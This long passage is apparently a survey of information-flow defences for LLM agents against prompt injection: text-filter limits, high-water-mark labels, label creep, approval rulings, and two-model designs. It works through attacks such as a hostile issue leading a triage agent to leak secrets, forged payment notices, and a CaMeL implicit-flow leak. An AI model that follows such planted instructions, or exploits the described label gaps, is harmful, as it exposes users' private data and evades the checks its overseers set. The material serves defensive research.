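Better training data and larger judges could improve these results but cannot remove one limit. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that this limit exists for authorisers, which are programs that work out from the user's request which actions an agent may take. They developed the argument to explain failures after compaction, but it also applies to a filter that checks text before it enters the model's context.

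Consider notices that tell an agent which account to pay. Some come from legitimate senders and others are forgeries. Let P_L be the probability distribution of everything the filter reads when a legitimate sender wrote the notice, and P_A the distribution when an attacker wrote it. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the filter admits a share p_L of legitimate notices and a share p_A of forged ones, then:

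p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The proof takes five steps:

1. Let g(t) be the probability that the filter admits text t. It lies between 0 and 1, and it depends only on t because the filter has no other information about who wrote the notice.
2. The share of legitimate notices admitted is the sum of P_L(t) × g(t) over all possible texts. The share of forged notices admitted is the sum of P_A(t) × g(t).
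3. Subtracting one sum from the other gives p_L − p_A = Σ [P_L(t) − P_A(t)] × g(t).
4. Texts that are more likely to be legitimate than forged add to this total, and texts that are more likely to be forged reduce it. The total is therefore largest when g(t) is 1 for the texts that are more likely to be legitimate and 0 for all others.
5. That largest total is the difference between the probabilities that P_L and P_A give to the set of texts more likely to be legitimate. This is exactly the total variation distance, so no filter can exceed it.

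A filter that admitted exactly this set of texts would reach the limit, so no tighter bound holds for every filter.

In the theorem by Fei and colleagues, g(t) is the probability that an authoriser permits a sensitive action, such as a payment to the account in the notice. The proof requires only that this probability depends on the text alone. The probability that a filter admits the notice also depends on the text alone, whether the filter is a small classifier or a large judge. For a sanitiser, g(t) can be the probability that the account number is still there after the rewriting.

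If the distance is 0.10 and the filter admits 95% of legitimate notices, it must also admit at least 85% of forged ones. If it is strict enough to admit only 5% of forged notices, it can admit at most 15% of legitimate ones.

A small example shows where such a distance could come from. Suppose there are three kinds of notice, and that a filter cannot tell legitimate and forged notices of the same kind apart:

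| Kind of notice | Share of legitimate notices | Share of forged notices |
|---|---|---|
| Account number only | 50% | 45% |
| Account number and a greeting | 40% | 35% |
| Account number and a deadline | 10% | 20% |

The filter best separates legitimate notices from forged ones by refusing every notice with a deadline. It then admits 90% of legitimate notices and 80% of forged ones, and the 10-point difference equals the distance. To admit 95% of legitimate notices, it must also admit half of the notices with a deadline, which raises the share of forgeries admitted to 90%, more than the 85% minimum that the bound allows.

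The attacker chooses how the forged notices look, so a defender cannot know the distance in advance. If the attacker copies the format and typical values of legitimate notices, and nothing else in the filter's input indicates who wrote them, the distance is zero. Every text-only filter then admits forged and legitimate notices at the same rate. More information can increase the distance. For example, if the user has already given the landlord's account number, the filter can compare it with the one in the notice. Reliable evidence of who sent the notice, such as a digital signature, would also help, but a check that uses it no longer relies on the text alone.

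### Where text checks still help

The limit is much less restrictive for planted instructions. An electricity company has no reason to put an instruction for an AI agent to abandon its task in a bill, so text containing one differs greatly from genuine bills, and the limit leaves room for an accurate filter. In the compaction experiments by Fei and colleagues, recent models marked planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but rarely marked false account details written as plain data. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a wider defence.

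How much these checks help depends on the user's request. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much each request leaves to outside content. In a fully specified task, the user might ask the agent to update an address and supply the new one. In one of the most open tasks, the user might ask it to do everything on a to-do list at a given URL. Adaptive attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent with PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the time on the most open ones.

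A to-do list consists of instructions, so a planted entry can look just like the others. A filter that removes instructions would also remove the user's own tasks, and one that keeps them may let the attacker's entry through. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE are three defences that restrict actions instead, and they kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of task. They often did not permit the attacker's action, however the planted text was worded. They also reduced utility; DRIFT lowered it by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini.

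## The high-water mark: one label for everything the model has read

An action gate that compares labels needs labels for how untrusted and how secret the material behind a proposed action is, but unlike a text filter, it doesn't have to assess an attacker's wording. An issue, a private file and the user's request all end up in one context, and the model's next output may draw on any of them.

The usual solution is to keep one label for the whole context, called the high-water mark. It combines the lowest trust level and the highest secrecy level of anything the model has read so far. If the triage agent reads an untrusted, public issue and then a trusted, private file, the mark becomes "untrusted, private", although neither item has that label.

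### From classified files to AI agents

The term "high-water mark" comes from ADEPT-50, a 1960s system for handling classified government and military information that let many people share one IBM computer. In *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (1969), Weissman compared the mark to a bathtub ring, which shows how high the water rose.

Each ADEPT file had one of four levels, from Unclassified to Top Secret, and could also belong to categories such as CRYPTO. Whenever a user's job opened a file, the system raised the job's mark to the file's level if that was higher, and added the file's categories. A job that opened a Confidential file in the category CRYPTO and then a Secret file without a category had the mark "Secret, CRYPTO". Any file the job created received the job's mark as its classification. Weissman reports that this method rarely classified a file too low,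 but tended to classify files created late in a job too high.

Access to existing files depended on the job's clearance and the file's list of permitted users, not on the mark. Under the published rules, a program could therefore have read a Secret file and written its contents to an existing Unclassified file. Agent defences use the mark to block such actions.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) generalised the idea. Its model has a set of security classes and a relation that defines where information in each class may flow. When a program combines information from two classes, the result belongs to their least upper bound, which is the least restrictive class that information from both may flow into. This rule and a few further assumptions, such as a finite number of classes, make the classes a lattice. ADEPT's pairs of levels and categories are one example. The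 model also allows a running program to have its own class, which can depend on everything the program has read.

ADEPT's mark dealt only with secrecy. In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the research organisation MITRE described a matching rule for integrity, called the low-water-mark policy. When a program reads something less trustworthy than itself, its own integrity drops to that level, and it may no longer change anything with higher integrity. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) applies this policy to agent memory in a design that has not yet been implemented. In that design, a summary gets the lowest authority among the texts that went into it.

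### High water, low water

The two names describe the same rule, because integrity falls as taint rises. Researchers also write the rule as a join (the least upper bound in a lattice of labels) if the most restrictive label is at the top, or as a meet (the greatest lower bound) if it is at the bottom.

| Work | How labels combine | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Weissman | Higher level, all categories | Up |
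| Costa and colleagues | Join: readers common to both, writers of either | Up |
| Kravchenko and colleagues | Meet: readers common to both, lower trust | Down |
| Hu and colleagues | Lowest authority of any input | Down |

In each case, further reading can only add restrictions. With the most restrictive label at the top, the mark rises as the agent reads.

### The update rule

In the labels that Costa and colleagues use, let R be the set of people who may read some content and W the set of people who could have written it. The label (R′, W′) is at least as restrictive as (R, W) if it has no additional readers and includes all the same possible writers:

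(R, W) ⊑ (R′, W′) if R′ ⊆ R and W ⊆ W′

Some pairs of labels have no order. "Untrusted, public" is more restrictive than "trusted, private" on integrity but less restrictive on confidentiality. Their join is "untrusted, private", which is at least as restrictive as each of them on both counts. In general, the join is:

(R, W) ⊔ (R′, W′) = (R ∩ R′, W ∪ W′)

If m is the mark before a read and ℓ is the label of the new content, the mark afterwards is m ⊔ ℓ. For example, suppose that Alice asks an agent for help, and that Alice, Bob and Carol may all see her request:

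| The agent reads | Readers of the item | Possible writers of the item | Readers in the mark | Writers in the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Alice, Bob, Carol | Alice | Alice, Bob, Carol | Alice |
| A project plan | Alice, Bob | Bob | Alice, Bob | Alice, Bob |
| A customer's email | Alice, Carol | The customer | Alice | Alice, Bob, the customer |
| The project plan again | Alice, Bob | Bob | Alice | Alice, Bob, the customer |

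After the third read, the agent may send what it writes only to Alice, because Bob isn't allowed to see the email and Carol isn't allowed to see the plan. Reading the plan a second time doesn't change this restriction.

The final mark would have been the same if the agent had read the email before the plan, because intersection and union give the same result in any order and however often a set appears. Kravchenko and colleagues prove an equivalent result for their labels, which is that the mark after n reads equals the starting label combined with all n contributions. The program can therefore compute the next label without keeping a list of earlier reads, as long as it stores the current label.

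The order still affects what the agent can do at each step, because the triage agent can post a public comment only before it reads a private file.

Kravchenko and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the mark can change. With 5 possible readers and 2 trust levels, the argument runs as follows:

1. Give "trusted" the value 1 and "suspicious" the value 0. Add the number of permitted readers to this value. The highest possible total is 5 + 1 = 6.
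2. Every real change removes at least one reader or lowers the trust level, so it reduces the total by at least 1.
3. The total cannot fall below 0, so at most 6 changes are possible.

The label can change at most |U| + |T| − 1 times, where |U| is the number of readers and |T| is the number of trust levels. A system that starts from a neutral label above all the others may need one more change. Many runs will have fewer, because one confidential file can remove several readers at once. Microsoft's labels, with two levels of integrity and three of confidentiality, allow at most three changes. The agent can continue to read and act after the label stops changing.

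### Why one label covers the whole context

A single label treats every output as if it came from everything in the context. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Any token that the model outputs may depend on any token in its context.
2. No reliable record exists of which tokens an output actually depended on.
3. Without such a record, a program that has to guarantee security must assume that every possible influence occurred.
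4. The least upper bound is the least restrictive label that all the inputs may flow into.

It follows that each output should get the least upper bound of the labels of everything the model read.

A tool call may depend on anything in the context because the agent loop sends the whole context to the model at each step. A sentence in a hostile issue can change a file name in a later tool call, even if the call contains none of the issue's words. Tool descriptions can have the same effect, so Costa and colleagues include the descriptions' labels too.

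When a conventional program runs `c := a`, an interpreter can record that the value of `c` came from `a` and not from `b`. A model has no such step to observe, because it computes each token from the whole context. There is therefore no record of which messages influenced an output. This premise is the most open to challenge. If someone could reliably identify those messages, the program could combine only their labels. Researchers are working on such narrower labels.

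The worst-case assumption is older than language models. In *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu (1993) points out that information could pass from anything a process reads to anything it writes, and argues that one must assume this happens unless one knows what the program does. If the labels on the inputs are correct, the high-water mark is never too permissive, but it is often stricter than necessary and can block legitimate work.

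Under the worst-case assumption, the least upper bound is the best available label, because a less restrictive label would ignore at least one input and a more restrictive one would block more actions without making the agent safer.

Hu and colleagues agree that anything in the context may influence the decision to call a tool, but they do not normally restrict that decision. Their design requires each sensitive value in the call, such as a payee, to come from a source with enough authority. This allows more calls, but the model may still make a wrong call with values from such sources. For standing permissions, such as paying the rent every month, they return to a rule for the whole context. The permission applies only if no untrusted content entered the context in which the model proposed the payment. Otherwise, the owner must approve the exact call.

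### What FIDES guarantees

The design by Costa and colleagues adds labels to the agent loop. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public.
2. Before each model call, the program joins the labels of all messages in the history. The model's response gets the resulting label, together with any restrictions from the tool descriptions.
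3. If the response is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument get the response's label. The program checks them against the policy and stops the run if the check fails.
4. If the tool runs, its result gets a label that combines those of the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool may read. Data that the tool may change gets this label too.

Because of the last step, text that was untrusted is still untrusted after the agent copies it into a file and later reads the file, so copying it is not a simple way round the check.

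Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the integrity policy, the program allows an action with serious consequences only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Under the confidentiality policy, it allows a message only if every recipient may read the contents. If a developer uses only the integrity policy, the agent can send out confidential data, but only when its context contains nothing untrusted. Costa and colleagues think it reasonable to treat such a release as intentional. A deliberate decision to let more readers see confidential content is called declassification.

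They prove that the labelled loop can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. If two data stores differ only in their confidential data, any given path the agent takes through its tools must have the same effect on public data in both. The property does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of path.

Denning distinguished these two kinds of flow in 1976. Copying a secret into a public file is an explicit flow. An implicit flow occurs when a secret determines whether something happens. For example, an agent might read a private file and start a public software build only if the file contains a certain word. The command to start the build needn't contain any private text, but anyone who sees the build learns that the file contains the word. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially stop the agent from taking publicly visible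 actions after it has read anything confidential.

The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- The model is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Deployed models often choose their outputs partly at random.
- The user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.
- The labels on the data are correct, and so are the declarations of what each tool may read and change.
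- The attacker learns nothing from side channels, such as the timing of a request or the length of a network packet.

### A stronger proof in the LLMbda calculus

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a broader property for the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Its basic operations include sending a message to a model, receiving the answer, clearing the conversation and making a temporary copy of it. Every value has a label. The conversation's label is again a high-water mark, the least upper bound of the labels of all messages sent to the model.

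The property is noninterference, meaning that data an observer isn't allowed to see has no effect on what the observer sees. It covers both implicit and explicit flows. The proof compares the probabilities of different outcomes, so it doesn't require a deterministic model. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

The theorem applies to every program in the language, including agents that run code written by a model. The proof for FIDES covers one particular agent loop. Garby and colleagues show why code needs special care with an example from CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program for the user's task and an interpreter tracks labels through it. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether an account balance is above a threshold, and the program does the following:

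1. It sets the variables `tmp` and `rich` to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, it sets `tmp` to false.
3. If `tmp` is true, it sets `rich` to false.
4. If `rich` is true, it emails the attacker.

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 3, so `rich` remains true. It also keeps its public label, because CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. The interpreter therefore allows the email, which reveals that the balance is high. When the balance is low, the program sends no email.

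A second leak in CaMeL comes from the code around its interpreter. When the policy blocks a program, an ordinary Python loop tries again, and nothing tracks labels through that loop. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. One bit matters little, but an attacker who can cause repeated attempts could recover the whole secret.

Agents sometimes need exceptions, such as accepting an untrusted value after a program has checked it. Deliberately treating untrusted content as trusted is called endorsement. LLMbda programs must make each endorsement explicitly, so a reviewer can find it in the code. A second theorem shows that endorsement relaxes only the integrity guarantee, and that the confidentiality guarantee still holds even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. Neither theorem shows that a particular endorsement was wise or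 that the developer labelled the sources correctly.

Garby and colleagues used Lean, a language with computer-checked proofs, to write both their proofs and the program that calls the model. They tested an agent built this way on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Its utility was about the same as CaMeL's without policy checks, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's utility. An attack can still succeed despite a proof about labels if the policy permits the action the attacker wants.

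### The triage agent, step by step

Microsoft's version of FIDES checks each tool call against the mark for the current run. By default, it also hides untrusted text from the main model. Microsoft's walk-through of the triage attack turns off the hiding, so the model reads the whole hostile issue and only the action gate protects the repository.

| Step | What happens | Result of the check | Mark afterwards |
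|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent has its instructions and the user's request | None needed | Trusted, public |
| 1 | The model calls `read_issue` | Allowed | Untrusted, public |
| 2 | The model reads the bug report and the planted request, and follows the request | None; the model has not yet proposed an action | Untrusted, public |
| 3 | The model calls `read_file` to get the secrets | Allowed | Untrusted, private |
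| 4 | The model calls `post_comment` with the secrets | Blocked, because the tool accepts only public content | Untrusted, private |

The run stays untrusted after reading the secrets file, even though the file is trusted. The mark keeps "untrusted" from the issue and adds "private" from the file.

If the planted request had asked for a change to a configuration file instead, the program would have blocked `write_file` straight after step 1. The two tools have different limits, so a different half of the mark stops each of them:

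| Mark | `post_comment` | `write_file` |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | Allowed | Allowed |
| Trusted, private | Blocked | Allowed |
| Untrusted, public | Allowed | Blocked |
| Untrusted, private | Blocked | Blocked |

Confidentiality alone stops the comment, and integrity alone stops the file change. Microsoft also describes the limit on `write_file` as a check on where the path and the new text come from. The two descriptions are equivalent when the model writes both the path and the text, because everything the model writes is labelled with the high-water mark.

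The user can override a block in this example, because Microsoft configured the agent to turn each one into a request for human approval. The request shows the tool and the label that caused the problem. A user who approved the comment in step 4 without reading it would publish the secrets. The labels guarantee that the program stops for approval, but the outcome then depends on the user's judgement.

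A similar defence can stop the attack one step earlier. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes a gateway between an agent and its tools that keeps one confidentiality label for each session. In the paper's example, the agent reads a hostile issue in a public repository, which gives the session a low label. The gateway then refuses to let the agent read a private repository. This keeps the private data out of the context, but it also blocks things that Microsoft's setup allows, such as reading a private file to answer the user's own question.

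Microsoft's announcement describes a default that treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so a missing label would change the trace. If the developer had forgotten to label `read_issue`, the mark would still be "trusted, public" after step 1, and the hostile issue could lead the agent to change files. If `read_file` had no label, the mark would still be public after step 3, and the program would post the secrets.

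## Why one untrusted read can block the rest of a task

Microsoft's triage agent is still marked "untrusted" after it finishes with a hostile issue. Even if it then read fifty trusted files, the program would still refuse every call to `write_file`. Security researchers use the term "label creep" for a running label becoming so restrictive that it blocks useful actions.

Label creep follows directly from the update rule. The mark after a read is m ⊔ ℓ, and a join is at least as restrictive as each of its parts:

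m ⊑ m ⊔ ℓ

Reader sets are combined by intersection and writer sets by union, so nothing the agent reads later can restore a dropped reader or remove a possible writer. Later reads therefore cannot lower the mark.

Once an untrusted issue enters the context, FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the issue. Microsoft lists this as a current limitation and is considering labels that apply to single messages and labels that weaken when the program compacts the context.

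### How quickly the mark rises

Suppose that each read has a 10% chance of being untrusted, independently of the others. The chance that the mark is still clean after n reads is 0.9ⁿ:

| Reads | Chance that the mark is still clean |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

Real reads are not independent. An agent working through a public inbox reads untrusted text right away, while one working on internal files may never read any. If untrusted reads cluster this way, more runs stay clean than the table suggests, but the others may lose their permissions almost immediately.

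The harm also depends on when in the task the agent reads untrusted content. In the following eight-step task, a maintainer asks an agent to prepare a software release and fix a reported bug. The agent can change a file only if its context is trusted.

| Step | What the agent does | Mark before the step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the maintainer's task list | Trusted | Allowed |
| 2 | Writes the release notes | Trusted | Allowed |
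| 3 | Reads a stranger's bug report | Trusted | Allowed; the mark becomes untrusted |
| 4 | Works out the cause of the bug | Untrusted | Allowed |
| 5 | Updates the version number in a file | Untrusted | Blocked |
| 6 | Reads the faulty source file | Untrusted | Allowed |
| 7 | Changes the source file to fix the bug | Untrusted | Blocked |
| 8 | Reports to the maintainer | Untrusted | Allowed |

The program blocks two of the three file changes. The new version number does not depend on the bug report, so the agent could update it before step 3. The agent cannot move the bug fix earlier, because the fix depends on what the report contains.

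Developers can also split a task among several agents, each with its own context and mark. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with randomly generated tasks and no language model. They measured the share of tool calls that either brought in a sensitive label or ran under one. This share fell when they used more agents, and fell further when they gave the sensitive tools to a few specific agents.

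The share of affected calls also depended on how the agents were connected. When two agents had no direct link, they passed information through other agents, which then picked up its label. In one test, the share of affected calls was about 5 percentage points higher in a star-shaped network with a central coordinator than in a network with a direct link for every exchange the task needed. The difference grew as tasks became longer. However, someone has to monitor each direct link, and a fully connected network has 10 links with 5 agents and 190 with 20.

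Even the ideal network did not prevent label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need ways to relax labels. Their measure overstates the practical loss when a policy would have allowed the affected calls anyway. Another approach, tested in *Sightline* (2026), is to drop the labels of inputs that seem not to have influenced an output. This removed half of the label creep but missed real influence in 3.9% of episodes.

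### Which changes can clear a block

A blocked agent may try again, reword its request or look for more information. Kravchenko and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 which of APPA's possible changes can help. The answer depends on the reason for the block:

| Reason for the block | Example | What can clear it |
|---|---|---|
| The context is not trusted enough, or a recipient may not read its contents | Changing a file after reading a hostile issue | Approval of the exact call, a trusted transformation of the data, or a cast |
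| A required earlier action is missing | Sending contract terms before logging a legal clearance | The missing action, or approval under a waiver |
| An earlier action rules this one out | Sending a second copy of an announcement that may go out only once | Approval under a waiver |
| The agent has not accepted a new restriction | Reading a private ticket when it may still need to post publicly | Acceptance, or reading the ticket in a child branch |

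The first row contains the blocks that label creep causes. Reading more data cannot clear them, because a read never raises the context's trust level or adds a permitted reader.

A transformation has to happen before the raw text enters the context. APPA then combines the context's label with the label of the cleaned version. If the agent has already read the original, cleaning a copy does not change the context's label. A cast helps when the program blocked the call because a source had no label.

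Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of an agent that fetches a customer's ticket, which is for internal readers only, and then has to open a public issue on GitHub. If trusted code first removes the private details, or the agent reads the ticket in a child branch that returns only a cleaned result, the agent can still post publicly. If it accepts the restriction and reads the ticket directly, its context can never again meet the requirement for a public post, and each public post then needs separate approval.

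When APPA refuses a call, it lists the ways to proceed that the policy still allows. Without these lists, one tested model's utility on an office-work benchmark fell to 35%. APPA builds each list by searching the changes that developers have registered. The search always finds a way to proceed if those changes allow one, and otherwise stops with an empty list. It would not discover an unregistered change, such as an administrator giving a recipient access to the document.

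### Approval for one exact call

In APPA, each approval, or "ruling" in Kravchenko and colleagues' terminology, applies to a single call. The program writes out the complete call, including the tool, recipient and content, and submits it to an authority, which may be a fixed rule, a person or another model. Developers set limits in advance on what each authority may approve. If the authority approves the call, the program runs it in the same step, and the approval cannot be used again.

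The ruling leaves the context's label unchanged. Suppose the triage agent has read both the hostile issue and a private file, and the maintainer approves a harmless comment, such as a note that the team has reproduced the build failure. The maintainer has judged only that comment, and the planted request and the private file's contents are still in the context. If the approval reset the label to "trusted, public", the agent could next post the private contents or change a file, and the program would no longer stop it.

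Theorem 6 states this formally. A ruling changes no label, so any trust or recipient requirement that failed before the approved call also fails after it. For example, posting a second comment needs another approval. If the approved call succeeds, it can still count as a completed action, so an approved call that logs a legal clearance can satisfy a later rule that requires one.

An attacker who completely controls a model can obtain only the exceptions that some authority has the power to grant. Within that limit, a person can still approve something harmful by mistake, and a model acting as the authority can make a wrong decision.

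### Relaxing a label with trusted code

Approving one call helps little when an agent needs the same information many times. Endorsement and declassification change the information's label, so later actions can use it freely, but a mistaken decision also affects all those actions.

A program can limit this risk by relaxing the label on a small part of the text. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes trusted code that releases a single value for a single purpose. In the triage agent, a model might suggest a file path from the bug report. The code would convert the path to a standard form, check it against trusted information about the repository and release it only for the path field of one particular tool. Everything else in the report would stay untrusted. An attacker could still name the wrong file if the policy permitted that file.

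Any such exception should also be robust, meaning that an attacker must not be able to influence the decision to relax a label. This principle was first applied to declassification, the release of private data. For example, if a program releases private data whenever the model outputs a confirmation that the user has agreed, a hostile issue can make the model output that confirmation, and the attacker effectively decides what to release. Planted text cannot affect the decision if the program accepts only one made before the agent read anything untrusted.

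The corresponding rule for endorsement is that a value must not influence its own check. The LLMbda calculus enforces part of this rule automatically. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the result of an endorsement keeps its untrusted label if untrusted data determined whether the program reached the endorsement.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, apply the rule to SA-CUA, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Suppose the user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post. The check has three steps:

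1. A component that has not seen the name works out what to expect, using only trusted sources such as the user's request or the planning model's own knowledge.
2. Ordinary code compares the name with that expectation. No model judges whether they match.
3. If they match, the program labels the name as trusted and shows it to the planning model.

An attacker can make this check fail by supplying the wrong name, but cannot get an arbitrary name past it. Asking a second model whether `termcolor` is the right package would not be robust, because the attacker could choose a name that includes an argument for approving it.

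Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for the same kind of work. These are the results with the open model Qwen3.8-27B as planner:

| Agent | Attack success, 65 tasks with planted instructions | Completed under attack | Completed on 99 harmless web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 46.2% | 95.4% | 90.9% |
| CaMeL-CUA | 0% | 18.5% | 9.1% |
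| SA-CUA | 0% | 86.2% | 50.5% |

In the attack figures, a task counts as lost if any of three runs failed. SA-CUA also resisted all 78 attacks that replaced a correct value with a false one of the same type, such as by swapping a colleague's address for a similar one.

The figure for harmless tasks is low partly because no trusted source can confirm some of the information they need. For example, a user may ask the agent to buy a laptop that meets some condition, but only the seller's description shows whether it does. If the user only asks the agent to follow the instructions on the screen, there is nothing to compare them with, so SA-CUA needs a more specific request. The check also depends on the choice of references. Seip and colleagues accept GitHub as a reference, although its users can write much of what appears there.

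A digital signature can help decide whether to make an exception, for instance by showing that a known maintainer wrote some documentation. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a signature does not establish that the text is safe or correct. An explicit policy must still specify which signed texts the agent may trust, and for what.

### Starting again in a fresh context

The task can also continue in a new context without the untrusted text. If the maintainer in the eight-step task starts a new session and asks only for the new version number, the context contains nothing from the bug report, so the mark is clean and the change is allowed without an exception.

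The bug fix is harder because the new session needs some information from the report, and whatever the old session passes on has to keep its label. Otherwise, a hostile instruction could enter the new context as an apparently trusted note. Likewise, APPA's child branches start with the parent's label, because a branch that received the parent's text with a clean label could reveal confidential data the parent had read. A fresh context therefore helps with the parts of a task that do not depend on the untrusted text, as reordering does.

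### Planning around the labels

In most of these systems, the model is not shown a policy before the program blocks a call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent whose model is shown the labels and each tool's policy in advance. Prudentia is built on FIDES, which hides untrusted text behind references. Before the model opens a hidden text, it must explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

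The agent can then either ask the user to endorse the text or open it without endorsement. The better choice depends on what the agent has to do next. Suppose an email lists ten tasks that each require a trusted context. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten after one approval, rather than needing a separate approval for each. If the agent only has to summarise the email for the user, it needs no approval, so asking for endorsement would waste the user's time.

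Prudentia has no equivalent option for declassification. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so the user must approve each release separately.

Prudentia was compared on AgentDojo with FIDES and two simpler agents. One of the simpler agents asks for approval before every action with consequences, and the other keeps a taint mark and asks only when an action fails the policy check. Each agent's reliance on people was measured by the share of tasks it completed with at most k approvals and by the total number of approvals across the tasks it completed.

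| Model | Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Asks every time | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Mark only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | Asks every time | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | Mark only | 38.4% | 72.2% | 39.4 |
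| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed more tasks than FIDES and needed less than a fifth as many approvals. With the older GPT-4o, FIDES did better without human help, so the benefit of planning depends on how well the model plans. The total number of approvals can be misleading because it leaves out failed tasks. FIDES needed few approvals with GPT-4o partly because it completed fewer tasks.

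On WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals with any of four models, and none of the attacks succeeded. Attacks diverted the agent that asks every time in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website, when no one was there to stop it. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks. WASP suits this design because its tasks are posting a comment or upvoting a post, which the agent can do without reading what strangers wrote.

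Planning makes tasks more expensive. With GPT-4o, an AgentDojo task cost about four to ten times as much with Prudentia as with the mark alone, though still less than seven US cents. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce this cost.

### Approval fatigue

All these counts assume that people approve legitimate actions and stop harmful ones. People who see many prompts may stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide properly. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't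 show what the script does.

A long record of approvals is weak evidence that a user trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. Tools such as Codex let users grant permission for a whole session instead of one action. This reduces the number of approval prompts but removes the protection of a ruling that covers only one call. If a user allows all comments for the session, the agent can later follow a planted request to post one without asking the user.

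One reply is that a program should ask less often and at better moments. Labels help because the program can skip the prompt when an action complies with the policy. Prudentia's results show that the number of prompts can fall sharply without a loss of utility. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals each run would need and assumed a person would grant them, so the results do not show whether people decide better when they see fewer prompts.

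Fewer approval prompts can also make each decision matter more. A user who endorses the email with ten tasks accepts everything in it, including any eleventh task an attacker has added. Ten separate approvals would show the user each action, but by the tenth the user may be approving without reading. The endorsement is also not robust in the strict sense, because the user judges the email by reading text that the attacker may have written.

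Another option is to ask the user to approve a plan before the agent starts, instead of prompting them at each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and again when it submits its changes. If the agent makes the plan before it reads anything untrusted, an attacker cannot add steps to it. But the maintainer in the eight-step task could approve only the general aim of fixing the bug, because the exact change depends on a report the agent has not yet read.

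## Keeping untrusted text out of the main context

An agent fixing a bug that a stranger reported needs some information from the report, so a fresh context is not enough. Several designs supply that information without letting the report itself into the agent's context, which keeps the high-water mark low.

Keeping untrusted text out of the main context also denies the attacker repeated chances to influence the model. *AgentSys* found that, in four-round tasks with an undefended agent, 61% of attacks succeeded if the planted text arrived in the first round, 15% if it arrived in the second, 6% in the third and none in the fourth.

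### Two models with different powers

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text and can only return an answer. In the triage agent, the privileged model could prompt the quarantined model to classify the problem in issue 17, and the quarantined model would read the issue and return "build failure".

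If the planted request fools the quarantined model, that model still cannot open the secrets file. It can return a false or hostile answer, however, so the protection depends on what the program does with the answer. Later designs handle this differently:

| Design | What the main model sees | What returns | Label on the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | A reference to the hidden text | A quarantined model's answer, behind another reference | The combined labels of the context and every text used |
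| CaMeL | The user's request, but no tool results | Values for the variables in a program | A record of each value's origin and permitted recipients |
| AgentSys | Selected fields from a tool's result | A structured object | None |
| APPA | The result of a child branch | A labelled value, a cleaned version or a completed form | The value's own label, or one that developers authorised in advance |

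### FIDES and its references

FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, hides text only if showing it would raise the context's mark. The program checks each part of a tool's result separately. When an email arrives in a trusted context, the model might see the date, with references in place of the subject and body. If the context is already untrusted, hiding more untrusted text would not lower the mark, so the program shows it.

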